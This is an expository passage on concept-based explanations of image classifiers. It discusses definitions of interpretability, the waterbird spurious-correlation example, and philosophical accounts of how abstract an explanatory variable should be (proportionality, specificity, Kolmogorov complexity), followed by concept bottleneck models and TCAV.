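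These similarity scores leave out about half of ACE's concepts and 30% of ConEx's, because people described only the concepts they recognised. The scores also rely on word vectors, which tend to treat opposites such as "left" and "right" as similar because they occur in similar sentences. The last two rows show that people can recognise a concept without being able to use it. MCD did at least as well as ACE on recognition, but people matched its concepts to the highlighted regions much less often.

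### Translating first or inferring first

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, define interpretability by whether a person and a model reach the same answer. Consider a model that looks at a picture of a 0 or a 1 and decides whether the number is even. A user can let the model compute its output and then translate the output into her own terms, as "even". Or she can translate the input first, as "this is not a one", and infer for herself that the number is even. The model is interpretable to her if both routes always lead to the same answer:

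τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

Here m is the model, h is the user's inference, and τ is the translation into the user's terms. Barbiero and colleagues call this property inference equivariance. If the equation holds only for some inputs, the model is partially interpretable. Because h is specific to a user, a model can be interpretable to a doctor but not to her patient.

They also give a formal definition of a concept, for which one needs a set of objects and a set of sentences that may be true of them. Start with the sentence "it is red" and collect all the objects of which it is true. Then list every sentence that is true of all those objects. If the list contains only "it is red", the sentence and the objects form a closed pair, and this pair is the concept "red". In symbols, a set of sentences T and a set of objects M form a concept if

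M = β(T) and T = γ(M),

where β(T) is the set of objects that satisfy every sentence in T, and γ(M) is the set of sentences that are true of every object in M. A translation is sound if it preserves such pairs. Translating "red" into the Latin *rubrum* is sound, but translating it into *unum*, "one", is not.

This definition resembles the classical theory, since an object either belongs to M or does not. Barbiero and colleagues also give a probabilistic version, in which an object may be red with a probability of 0.9. That allows for uncertainty, but it doesn't quite capture prototypes. A penguin, for example, is an atypical bird, but anyone who knows what a penguin is would be certain that it is a bird.

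The main benefit of concepts in this account is that they reduce the number of cases to check. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible images of 100 black or white pixels. A computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. If the output depends on the image only through 10 yes-or-no concepts, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to check. At ten seconds each, a person could compare her own conclusions with the model's outputs in under three hours.

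The smaller number covers only the step from concepts to output. Someone must also establish that the model assigns the right concept values to images, and there are still 10³⁰ images. For this step, Barbiero and colleagues assume that the translation is sound and that the concepts retain the information relevant to the task. These are strong assumptions, because a variable doesn't match its name if the model assigns that concept to the wrong images.

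The two routes can also agree when the names are wrong. In another of their examples, a model has two concepts with the Latin names *nulla* (meant for zero) and *unum* (meant for one). When it sees a 0, it sets *unum* to 1 and *nulla* to 0, and correctly concludes that the number is even. If the translation turns *unum* into "zero" and *nulla* into "one", both routes give the right answer for every picture, although the names are the wrong way round. An explanation that cites *unum* would mislead a user who reads Latin. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the developer needs additional information to choose the intended translation.

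### Changing one concept at a time

In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) start from communication between a machine and a particular person. A doctor may need the word "intraepithelial", which her patient would not understand. The paper imagines a control panel with one knob for each of the person's concepts. When the person turns the "size" knob, the object in the picture grows, and she watches the machine's variables. If one variable responds only to that knob, and in a way she can follow, she can call it "size".

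A variable M is aligned with a concept G if its value depends only on G and random noise, and if it meets two conditions:

1. As long as G stays fixed, M does not change, even when someone forces the other concepts to change.
2. As G increases, the average value of M always rises or always falls.

Suppose size runs from 0 to 10. The variable 3 × size + 2 is aligned with size. The variable size + redness violates the first condition, because painting the object red would change the variable. The variable (size − 5)² depends only on size but violates the second condition, because it equals 1 for both size 4 and size 6. A person who sees only the variable therefore cannot tell which size the object has.

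The word "force" separates this definition from a comparison with human labels. If all the large objects in a collection happen to be red, a variable for size and a variable for size + redness will both agree perfectly with people's judgements of which objects are large. Only an intervention, such as painting a large object blue, can distinguish the two. An aligned variable therefore can't have concept leakage, where a variable carries hidden information about other concepts.

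One concept sometimes affects another. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so a change in temperature should change the variables for both temperature and colour. Marconato and colleagues extend their definition to such cases, but still require the temperature variable to stay the same if someone only paints the metal.

Barbiero and colleagues consider their own account simpler because it needs no causal model of how the images come about. It also covers the reasoning from concepts to output, whereas alignment concerns only what the variables stand for. But a user turning the knobs would notice the swapped Latin names, because changing the picture from 0 to 1 would raise *nulla* instead of lowering it. Strictly speaking, alignment allows this reversal, since a variable may fall as its concept rises.

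Marconato and colleagues do not claim that alignment guarantees understanding, since a reader may be distracted or overwhelmed. Alignment also doesn't have to be perfect. A program that sorts apples by ripeness needs a variable that handles red and green correctly, but how that variable responds to blue may never matter. Marconato and colleagues cite a study by Marti and colleagues to support the view that people can communicate without fully agreeing on meanings. The study is weak support because it measured disagreement, not how well people communicated, and Marti and colleagues conclude that such differences probably interfere with political and social debate.

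Alignment with a human concept also doesn't show that the model uses the variable. Probes are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept in a network's activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on networks' internal workings, points out that a probe can succeed on activations that have no effect on the output, and therefore recommends probes only as a source of hypotheses.

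### Waterbirds and water

To see where these accounts differ, suppose a network has an internal variable that someone has named "waterbird". The variable responds to water in the background. In the available collection of photographs, it is 1 for waterbirds and 0 for other birds, because only the waterbirds are in front of water. The first four rows of the table are photographs from this collection, and the last two are new.

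| Photograph | Waterbird? | Water in the background? | Variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on a lake | yes | yes | 1 |
| Gull over the sea | yes | yes | 1 |
| Sparrow in a wood | no | no | 0 |
| Woodpecker in a wood | no | no | 0 |
| Duck on a lawn | yes | no | 0 |
| Sparrow by a river | no | yes | 1 |

On the original collection, the variable has a name and picks out the same examples as people do. People shown the photographs where it equals 1 would probably all write "waterbirds" or "seabirds". It could also be meaningful, coherent and important by Ghorbani and colleagues' criteria. But people would draw the wrong inferences from it. A reader who learns that "waterbird" raised the score will expect the duck on the lawn to get a high score too. The matching task in *ConEx* might reveal the problem, but only if the program highlighted the lake and not the duck.

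Barbiero and colleagues' definition of a concept shows what is missing from the collection of four photographs. Its waterbirds are the duck on the lake and the gull, and two sentences are true of both: "it is a waterbird" and "there is water in the background". Because the second sentence is true of every waterbird in the collection, "waterbird" is not a separate concept relative to these four photographs. Adding the duck on the lawn leaves "it is a waterbird" as the only sentence true of all the waterbirds. Adding the sparrow by the river likewise leaves "there is water in the background" as the only sentence true of all the photographs with water in the background.

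Inference equivariance gives the right result in principle, because it has to hold for every possible input, including ducks on lawns. In practice, any check on the original collection would succeed, and Barbiero and colleagues warn that checking the training examples doesn't guarantee anything about new ones. Checking all 1,024 combinations of concepts wouldn't help, because the error occurs before the concept has a value.

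Alignment identifies the error directly. If one keeps the duck and replaces the lake with a lawn, the variable falls from 1 to 0, although the bird is still a waterbird. The variable is aligned with a different concept, water in the background, and renaming it would make the explanation accurate. This remedy does not always work. The variable

0.4 × waterbird + 0.6 × water

would also equal 1 or 0 on the first four photographs, but it would be 0.4 for the duck on the lawn and 0.6 for the sparrow by the river. It mixes two concepts, so neither name is correct.

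The psychological theories differ about how serious the mistake is. According to the classical theory, the conditions for being a waterbird must apply to possible cases as well as observed ones, so classifying every bird in the collection correctly is not enough. People with a causal theory of animals would say that a duck stays a duck wherever it is standing, just as the children said of the skunk. The mistake is less serious under the prototype theory, because a typical waterbird is on or near water and people may well use the background as evidence themselves. Unlike this variable, though, a person can correct her first impression by looking more closely at the duck on the lawn.

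*Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) tested whether accuracy can hide such errors in real networks. The researchers trained probes for 148 concepts in a widely used image network. Each probe gives a concept activation vector, a direction in the network's internal activations that separates examples of the concept from other images. For "horse", they collected images without horses that the probe had misclassified as horses, and trained a second probe to detect images like these. The second probe's training data contained no horses. Averaged over all concepts, such probes still detected the concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

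An accuracy in the seventies is therefore poor evidence that a probe has found the concept it is named after. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also argue that ordinary probes rely heavily on things that merely accompany the concept. Their evidence is that the directions of the two kinds of probe had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, while those for "sink" and "toilet", two concepts that share a setting, had only 0.44. This argument is less convincing, because the second probe's training images were selected using the first, so the second would partly resemble the first whatever the first had learned. Some of the images mistaken for horses may also have contained real similarities to them, such as a cow's legs.

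The most direct check is to change the concept in the input and see whether the variable changes too. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example of turning a dog in an image into a cat. This is fairly easy for waterbirds, since one can paste a duck onto a lawn or photograph one there. DeGrave and colleagues found it much harder for an irregular pigment network. A developer can then look for natural photographs in which either the pigment network or the features that usually accompany it appear without the other, but she may find very few.

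## How abstract a variable should be

A variable can match a human concept and still be too specific or too general to explain an output. Suppose a network labels a photograph "café" because it shows a coffee cup. "White espresso cup", "coffee cup" and "object" are all familiar concepts that fit the photograph. But a reader who is told that the white espresso cup led to the label may expect a blue one to change it, and a reader who is told only that an object did may expect a shoe to produce the same label.

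### The pigeon that pecks at red

Philosophers usually discuss this problem with an example that Stephen Yablo published in 1992. A pigeon has learned to peck at red targets but not at targets of other colours. One day it sees a scarlet target and pecks. In a later version, the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had given it food, tickled its chin or run an electric current through part of its brain. Three explanations are then available:

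1. The pigeon pecked because the target was scarlet.
2. The pigeon pecked because the target was red.
3. The pigeon pecked because of something stimulating, which means a red target, food, a tickle or an electric current.

Most people prefer "red". "Scarlet" adds a detail that made no difference, since crimson would have had the same effect, and "something stimulating" leaves out what actually happened. Philosophers call the task of justifying this preference the Goldilocks problem.

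Woodward's solution is proportionality, the requirement that a cited cause be neither more specific nor more general than the effect depends on. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The purpose of an explanation is to identify interventions that would have changed the outcome.
2. An explanation does this better if it gives accurate information about when the outcome would have been different.
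3. It also does this better if it gives only such information, and so does not separate values of the cause that have the same effect.
4. Other things being equal, the values of the cause should therefore line up one to one with the values of the effect.

*Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem* (Blanchard, 2020) shows that the result for "scarlet" depends on what "scarlet" is contrasted with. The table compares the variable "red or not" with two ways of turning "scarlet" into a variable.

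| Variable | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarlet or not | Scarlet; any other colour | Wrongly implies that the pigeon would ignore crimson |
| Exact shade | Scarlet, crimson, cyan and so on | Accurate, but separates shades that have the same effect |
| Red or not | Red; any other colour | Accurate, with no unnecessary distinctions |

"Red or not" is a coarsening of the exact shade, meaning it merges several values into one. According to proportionality, a variable should be as coarse as possible without merging values that have different effects.

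The third premise is open to doubt. Shapiro and Sober imagine a quantity X that makes Y equal 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. If X is in fact 3, it seems odd to insist that Y is 6 because X is either 3 or 22. Woodward later dropped the premise, so he no longer ranks "red or not" above the exact shade, though Blanchard is not convinced he had to. People who explain AI models have a practical reason to keep the premise, since no reader can track every difference in pixel values.

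Proportionality is only one of Woodward's requirements. He holds that a choice of variables is good if it serves the purpose of the inquiry, which for him is to represent and explain causes. Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, lists the seven criteria that follow from this:

1. There is a clear answer about what would happen if someone changed the variable.
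2. Changing it has an unambiguous effect on the other variables of interest.
3. One can, at least in principle, change it whatever values the other variables have.
4. The variables satisfy the causal Markov condition: once one knows a variable's direct causes, nothing except its own effects gives any further information about it.
5. The causal relationships are as close to deterministic as possible.
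6. The relationships remain stable when background conditions change.
7. A diagram with arrows from causes to effects shows accurately what depends on what.

Total cholesterol has an ambiguous effect on heart disease. The requirement that variables can change independently rules out treating "red" and "scarlet" as separate causes in the same model, because nobody can make a target scarlet without making it red.

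### Too abstract to be useful

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that Woodward's account either fails to select "red" or selects something far more abstract. A variable with just two values, scarlet and cyan, is as proportional as "red or not". Changing the target from scarlet to cyan stops the pecking, so the two values match pecking and not pecking one to one. One can construct such a variable for any outcome by contrasting the exact circumstances that occurred with one other exact set of circumstances in which the outcome would have been different.

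McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, replies that a variable's values must cover every relevant possibility. "Scarlet or cyan" is normally not an acceptable variable, because a target could also be beige or olive green. It would be acceptable near a factory that makes paint in only these two colours, and "scarlet" would then be a good explanation. Similarly, McDonald argues that people who say drinking hemlock killed Socrates usually assume that drinking it was the only way he could have taken it. Their claim is therefore still proportional, even though eating the leaves would also have killed him.

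Critics object that people agree about such examples even when nobody has specified the context. McDonald answers that listeners fill in the context, as they do in any conversation. Readers of an AI explanation may not be able to, because they often don't know what other inputs the model might receive. A developer who follows McDonald would have to tell them which images count as possible.

McDonald requires the values to cover only the possible colours. Franklin-Hall considers a broader requirement, that the values cover every circumstance that could make the pigeon peck or not peck. "Red or not" fails this requirement because it leaves out food and tickling, and "something stimulating" becomes the best explanation. The requirement would also spoil ordinary scientific explanations. Where an ecologist might explain a fall in rabbit numbers by an increase in foxes, it would substitute "more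 foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens".

Stability, the sixth criterion, does not ensure that explanations use "red" rather than a variable that combines several causes of pecking. A red target makes the pigeon peck only if there is light, while food may need moving air to carry its smell. A variable that combines them depends on both conditions, so its effect is less stable, but Franklin-Hall removes this problem by including the conditions in the variable. It becomes "a red target and light, or food and moving air", and so on for every other cause. This variable is proportional, covers every case and is perfectly stable, but nobody would use it. The equivalent for a classifier would be "belongs to the set of images that this model scores as melanoma", which is always accurate but of no use to a doctor.

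Franklin-Hall concludes that the account needs to limit which variables are eligible. It could admit only natural properties, but Woodward wants to avoid metaphysical commitments, and philosophers might just copy the list of natural properties from existing science. John Campbell proposes preferring variables that people can currently manipulate. This favours psychological explanations of behaviour over neurological ones, because it is easier to talk to someone than to alter her neurons. But the right level of explanation would then change whenever someone invented a new tool.

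### Alternatives and separate causes

Blanchard thinks Woodward's account can exclude "something stimulating" without a list of natural properties. He calls explanation A more abstract than explanation B if B's cause entails A's cause, but not the reverse. "Red" is more abstract than "scarlet" because a scarlet target must be red, while a red one could be another shade, and "something stimulating" is more abstract than either.

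Moving from "scarlet or cyan" to "red or not" only adds information. A reader still knows that cyan would have stopped the pecking, and now also knows that green would have stopped it and crimson would not. Moving from "red" to "something stimulating" loses information. A reader who knows that the target was red can infer that changing its colour would have been enough to stop the pecking, but one who knows only that something stimulated the pigeon cannot, because the cause might have been food.

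This happens because shades exclude each other, whereas a red target and food can occur together. Blanchard therefore counts wider coverage as an advantage only when the additional circumstances are alternatives to those already covered. That removes the reason to prefer "something stimulating" but gives no reason to prefer "red", so he adds a principle he calls Specificity. Suppose X₁ equals 1 whenever at least one of X₂, X₃, …, Xₙ equals 1. If changing X₂ alone would have changed the outcome, but changing any of the others alone would not, then X₂ gives a better explanation than X₁, other things being equal.

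Here X₁ is "something stimulating", X₂ is "red", and the others include food and tickling. Recolouring the target would have stopped the pecking, but withholding food would not, because none had been offered, so "red" is better. The principle does not also make "scarlet" better than "red", because recolouring the target blue rules out scarlet and every other shade of red at once.

Blanchard gets similar results for a window broken by a rock that hits it at 3.8 metres per second, when any speed above 3 would have broken it. "Faster than 3 metres per second" is better than the exact speed, because the possible speeds exclude each other. It is also better than "faster than 3 metres per second, or a bomb exploded nearby", because a rock and a bomb are separate causes and there was no bomb.

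Redundant causes complicate the principle. If the pigeon sees a red target and someone tickles it at the same time, removing either cause alone changes nothing. The same could happen with the melanoma system of Chanda and colleagues, which requires at least two characteristics from a list. When a lesion has three, removing any one leaves the diagnosis unchanged. Blanchard handles such cases by asking whether the variable would have made a difference if another cause had been absent. By that test, each of the three characteristics is part of the explanation.

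Blanchard's principle applies only to single events. If someone asks why pigeons peck in general, Blanchard accepts a list of everything that makes them peck. A patient who asks about one melanoma score may therefore need a less abstract explanation than a developer who asks what raises the classifier's scores overall.

### A yellow picture labelled "banana"

Buijsman applies these ideas to the classifier that labelled a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana". One could explain the label by the colours of particular pixels, by the yellow shovel, or by the picture being mostly yellow. The pixel colours entail that there is a yellow shovel, and since the shovel fills most of the picture, this entails that the picture is mostly yellow. "Mostly yellow" is therefore the most abstract of the three.

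To explain why a classifier labels a yellow shovel "banana", Buijsman prefers colour as a variable to the individual pixels, because the classifier probably doesn't need exactly those pixels to be yellow. The classifier labels red and blue shovels correctly, which shows that the shovel's colour mattered, but not that it would label any mostly yellow picture "banana". Testing that would require yellow pictures with other contents.

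Like Blanchard, Buijsman needs something to stop explanations from becoming too abstract. "Living room, because there are mid-sized objects" may be true of a classifier, but "because there is a table" is more helpful. He turns Blanchard's principle into a definition of "more specific", in which G is the generalization that links the variables to the output. A variable x₁ is more specific than x₂ if two conditions hold:

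1. x₂ is a function of x₁ and some other variables.
2. When x₁ has its actual value, changing those other variables changes neither x₁ nor the output that G gives for x₂.

Buijsman recommends the more specific of two explanations, or the more abstract one if neither is more specific. "Red" is more specific than "something stimulating", because adding food neither changes the target's colour nor stops the pecking. "Scarlet" is not more specific than "red", because a target that becomes bordeaux is no longer scarlet.

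This rule can give the wrong result for pixels. Suppose a picture has five pixels, pixels 1, 2 and 3 are yellow, and the classifier outputs "banana" whenever at least three are yellow. "Mostly yellow" means that at least one of the ten possible groups of three is entirely yellow. Other groups can become yellow without changing pixels 1, 2 and 3 or the output. "Pixels 1, 2 and 3 are yellow" is therefore more specific than "mostly yellow", so the rule prefers it.

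Blanchard's principle has the same problem, since the output depended only on that group. Both accounts rely on the fact that a target can't be two shades at once, but one pixel's colour doesn't rule out another's, so a solution that works for the pigeon may fail for images.

### Redow and the shortest description

Lemeire and Buijsman (2025) present another counterexample in *Defining and Evaluating the Degrees of Abstraction in Explanations with Kolmogorov Complexity*. Suppose a pigeon pecks at red and yellow targets, and let "redow" mean red or yellow. "Redow" is more abstract than "red", and "red" is not more specific, because red and yellow exclude each other. By Blanchard's criteria, the pigeon pecked because the target was redow, but Lemeire and Buijsman think it is better to mention red and yellow separately.

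But merging colours sometimes makes sense. If a pigeon pecks at bright red, bright orange and bright yellow, "bright colour" seems better than the list. Lemeire and Buijsman suggest this is because one can test for brightness directly. The HSV system describes a colour by hue, saturation and value, where value is a single number for brightness. Redow has no such number, and even a range of hues would not work, because orange lies between red and yellow.

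To make this exact, they use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of bits. A string of 1,000 bits that repeats "0001" has a short program, which writes "0001" 250 times. A random string of the same length usually needs a program of about 1,000 bits, because the program has to contain the whole string. For a set S, the complexity K(S) is the length of the shortest program that decides whether any given object belongs to S.

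A set S is K-decomposable if one can divide it into two different, non-empty subsets S₁ and S₂ that together make up S, such that

K(S) =⁺ K(S₁) + K(S₂ | p₁).

Here p₁ is the shortest program for S₁, and K(S₂ | p₁) is the length of the shortest program for S₂ when p₁ is available. The sign =⁺ means "equal up to a constant". A variable is uniform if its set is not K-decomposable. The table gives the intended results.

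| Variable | Possible split | What the split adds to the description | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Scarlet and other reds | A boundary around scarlet | Uniform |
| Redow | Red and yellow | Nothing, since redow already needs both tests | K-decomposable |
| Bright colour | Bright red and other bright colours | Limits on hue | Uniform |
| Square | Small and large squares | A size threshold | Uniform |

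To explain one output, Lemeire and Buijsman look for a set that contains the input, consists only of inputs with the same output, and is not K-decomposable. The explanation is optimal if no larger set meets these conditions. If a pigeon pecks at every red and the target is scarlet, the optimal set is all red targets. This is still true if the pigeon also pecks at yellow, because "redow" (red or yellow) is K-decomposable. If the pigeon pecks at all bright colours, the optimal set is all brightly coloured targets, and if it pecks only at scarlet, the set is all scarlet targets. Similarly, for a classifier that detects squares of every size, the optimal explanation is "square" rather than "small square".

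An explanation may also need several variables. Its set must then be the overlap of the variables' sets, and describing those sets one after another must take no more bits than describing the overlap. For example, "big red rectangle" combines "big", "red" and "rectangle". No variable's set may lie entirely inside another's, so one cannot add "quadrilateral" to "rectangle".

This approach handles the yellow picture better than the definition of "more specific". "Most pixels are yellow" is a short instruction to count, while separating one group of pixels from the rest requires describing that group. The approach also shows why a decision tree may be a poor source of variables. A tree needs many branches to list the 32 black squares of a chessboard, but a program only has to check whether the sum of the row and column numbers is even.

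The account can mislead readers who want to know what would have changed the output. Lemeire and Buijsman treat an explanation as a sufficient condition, so "red" can be optimal even though the pigeon also pecks at yellow. A reader may wrongly infer that a yellow target would have prevented the pecking, which is why proportionality favours "redow" (red or yellow). Lemeire and Buijsman do allow "red or yellow" as an explanation of the pigeon's behaviour in general, and it would be safer to use it for the single peck too.

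### Measuring the shortest description

No algorithm can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. One can show that a set has a description of a certain length by writing it down, but it is much harder to prove that no shorter one exists. Lemeire and Buijsman reply that the shortest program is often beyond dispute in simple cases. For neural networks with millions of parameters, they propose using the definitions to compare explanations rather than to find the best one. They add that other measures of description length could replace Kolmogorov complexity. These replies make the account usable as a guide, but a developer who compares two explanations is still comparing the shortest programs she has found, and shorter ones may exist.

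A more serious difficulty is the equality up to a constant. Ignoring a constant makes sense for a series of ever longer strings, because a fixed difference eventually becomes negligible. But any two particular lengths differ by some constant, so the equality always holds for a single set like the squares. Lemeire and Buijsman are right that a size threshold makes the description of the squares longer, but a simple threshold such as one centimetre adds only a few bits, and a single successful split is enough to make a set K-decomposable.

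As an invented example, suppose a test for red takes 40 bits, a test for yellow takes 15 more once we have the test for red, and combining them with "or" takes 3. Redow then takes 58 bits, and its parts take 55. Suppose also that a test for squares takes 60 bits, a size threshold takes 8, and reversing the threshold takes 4. The set of squares then takes 60 bits, and its parts take 72.

If we ignore differences of up to 5 bits, redow is K-decomposable and "square" is uniform, as intended. But redow becomes uniform if we ignore no differences, and "square" becomes K-decomposable if we ignore differences of up to 20 bits. The definition therefore needs a margin, which Lemeire and Buijsman don't give.

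The lengths also depend on the programming language. Lemeire and Buijsman point out that a program of some fixed length C can translate between two languages, so the choice of language changes a complexity by at most C. That difference matters little for very long descriptions, but for a test as short as the one for red, C may be larger than the complexity itself.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem in 1955 with the word "grue". It applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. "Bleen" is the same with green and blue exchanged. To English speakers, "grue" is obviously more complicated than "green". But people who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen". In the same way, redow would be uniform in a programming language if the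 language had a built-in test for it and required extra instructions to separate red from yellow.

Franklin-Hall accepts that whether a variable counts as a disjunction, an "or" of several things, depends on the language. Lemeire and Buijsman similarly accept that it depends on the available measurements. If researchers found that red targets, food and tickling all activated the same part of the pigeon's brain, they could detect "something stimulating" with a single measurement, and "something stimulating" could be a good, uniform explanation. Similarly, a developer who can inspect a network's activations might find one that responds equally to red and yellow. Redow would then be a single quantity for the developer, but not for a user who sees only the picture.

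It may therefore be most sensible to build an explanation from concepts the reader already has. A dermatologist understands "irregular pigment network" as a single term, but her patient needs a long definition. The right degree of abstraction then depends on the reader's vocabulary and, on some accounts, on what the reader has to decide.

### Choosing from what is available

Rice argues that scientists rarely have a free choice of variables. Data, measurements, mathematical techniques and computing time limit what they can put in a model, a constraint he calls the "tyranny of availability". He thinks Woodward's criteria are sound but too narrow, since many models have purposes other than causal explanation. Limited resources, however, affect almost everyone who builds a model.

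His main example is Martha Garlick and colleagues' 2011 model of chronic wasting disease, a fatal brain disease, in mule deer. Deer move slowly through land with food and shelter and quickly through land without them, so an average over the whole landscape would be misleading. Including every small detail would have made the model too slow. Garlick and colleagues used homogenization, a technique also used in physics, to average over medium-sized regions in a way that reflects the variation inside them.

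Rice reports that the modellers divided the land into blocks of 30 by 30 kilometres because measurements of deer movement were available at that scale. They ignored differences between seasons and between the sexes to apply the technique. Simulating one year took 3.85 seconds, compared with 45 hours for the detailed model. For these purposes, the blocks did not need to be natural units or good targets for intervention.

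Rice concludes that practical limits come first in a sense, because scientists can apply other criteria only to the variables that remain. Scientists can usually claim only that a variable is the best of those available. Rice recognizes that common practice is not automatically good practice, and he points to the deer model's success as evidence that the choice of variables was justified. The success shows that the available variables were good enough for the purpose, but others might have been better.

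Rice writes about scientific models in general, but explanations of AI models face similar limits. A developer can easily compute the contrast of a lesion's texture, but she needs dermatologists to label its pigment network. Such limits often result from earlier decisions about what to record, and paying for new labels can change them. Proportionality still matters within the limits of the available data. The deer data determined the smallest blocks that the model could distinguish, but a modeller could still ask whether two neighbouring blocks affect the spread of the disease differently enough to keep them separate.

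## Methods that use concepts people name in advance

To get explanations in a dermatologist's or a birdwatcher's own terms, a developer can start from a list of those terms. She can build the list into a concept bottleneck model, whose output depends only on the listed concepts, or use concept activation vectors to test how a trained model's output responds to each concept. Both methods require people to choose the concepts and provide labels or examples, and the explanations can't include a concept that nobody listed.

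### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, returned to an older idea of predicting in two steps. A function g maps an input x, such as a knee X-ray, to a list of concept values ĉ, such as the severity of a bone spur. A second function f maps these values to the output ŷ, such as a grade of arthritis:

ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ).

The image can affect the output only through ĉ, the bottleneck. To convert an ordinary network, the developer resizes one layer to have one activation per concept and trains each activation to match the labels for its concept. She needs these labels only for the training images.

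There are three ways to train the two functions:

- Independent: g learns to predict the concept labels from the images, and f learns to predict the output from the true concept labels. Only when the model is in use does f receive g's predictions.
- Sequential: g learns as before, and f then learns from g's predictions, so it can adapt to g's typical mistakes.
- Joint: g and f learn together, by minimizing the error in the output plus λ times the error in the concepts.

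The number λ sets how much weight joint training gives to predicting the concepts correctly. If λ is close to zero, the result is an ordinary network whose concept layer need not match the concept labels. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training.

Koh and colleagues tested all three on 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 photographs of birds. The knee models predicted ten signs of arthritis, such as narrowing of the joint space, and used them to predict a severity grade between 0 and 3. The bird models predicted 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and used them to identify one of 200 species. The table compares these models with an ordinary network. The knee column gives the root mean square error, a typical distance between the predicted and the true grade.

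| Training | Error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On the bird task, the bottleneck reduced accuracy. The joint model came closest to the ordinary network because joint training can adjust the concepts to suit the task, but this also makes concept leakage easier.

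The bird models got about 97% of individual attributes right. Koh and colleagues also trained probes to detect the same attributes in the ordinary network's activations, and these were right 91% of the time. A network trained only to classify species apparently does not represent all the attributes clearly, so a developer who knows which concepts she wants does better to train for them.

Concepts can also make a model less dependent on backgrounds. In another experiment, Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds and the joint bottleneck model 48%. Black wings occur in many species and therefore on many backgrounds, so the background is a poor clue to wing colour. This benefit depends on which concepts are listed, because a concept that occurred in only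 one species would be as closely tied to its background as the species itself.

### Correcting a concept at test time

If a radiologist notices that the "bone spur" in the model's list is a flaw in the image, she can set its value to zero, and f recomputes the grade. The same operation gives counterfactual explanations, such as "without a narrow joint space, the model would not have predicted severe arthritis".

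Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with their true labels. Correcting two concepts reduced the error in the knee grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model was the most accurate of the three, because its f had learned from true labels. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) report in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* that an independently trained f has an error of 0.16 when it receives all ten true values. But in a joint model with a λ of only 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with their true labels made the predicted grades slightly less accurate.

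The results for birds are optimistic because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels. A "correction" therefore supplied the species' usual wing colour, even if the photograph showed a differently coloured juvenile. This gave the model some information about the species, which an unsure birdwatcher would not have. Neither test included radiologists or birdwatchers, and Koh and colleagues say it would take studies with people to show that a radiologist and a model do better together than either alone.

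### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), a method designed for use on trained networks without retraining them. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras. She collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and records the activations at one layer. She then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.

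In an invented example, a layer has only two activations, a₁ and a₂, and a classifier counts an image as striped if 3a₁ + 4a₂ > 10. The vector (3, 4) is perpendicular to the boundary 3a₁ + 4a₂ = 10. Dividing this vector by its length, 5, gives the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8).

The next step is to ask how the zebra score h of a particular photograph would change if its activations moved slightly in the direction v. This is the directional derivative:

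S = ∇h · v = 0.6 × ∂h/∂a₁ + 0.8 × ∂h/∂a₂.

The two components of the gradient ∇h are the rates at which the zebra score rises with each activation. The table shows S for four photographs of zebras, calculated from invented gradients.

| Photograph | Gradient | Calculation | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 | 2.0 |
| B | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 − 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C | (−6, 0.5) | −3.6 + 0.4 | −3.2 |
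| D | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 + 0.4 | 0.7 |

The TCAV score is the share of photographs for which S is positive, here 3 out of 4, or 0.75. It depends only on the sign of S, so photograph B counts as much as A, although its S is a tenth of the size. The average of the four values is slightly negative, at −0.075, even though three of them are positive. Kim and colleagues note that one could instead use a measure that takes size into account.

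Even a random set of pictures yields a vector. To guard against meaningless results, Kim and colleagues train the classifier many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random pictures. They accept a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed a high score for "dotted" in zebras.

To check TCAV against a known answer, its developers trained networks on photographs of cabs, cucumbers and zebras with captions written in the images, some of them wrong. They then removed the captions to see how far each network had relied on them. The TCAV scores followed the same pattern. When 50 people used saliency maps to judge whether the picture or the caption had mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

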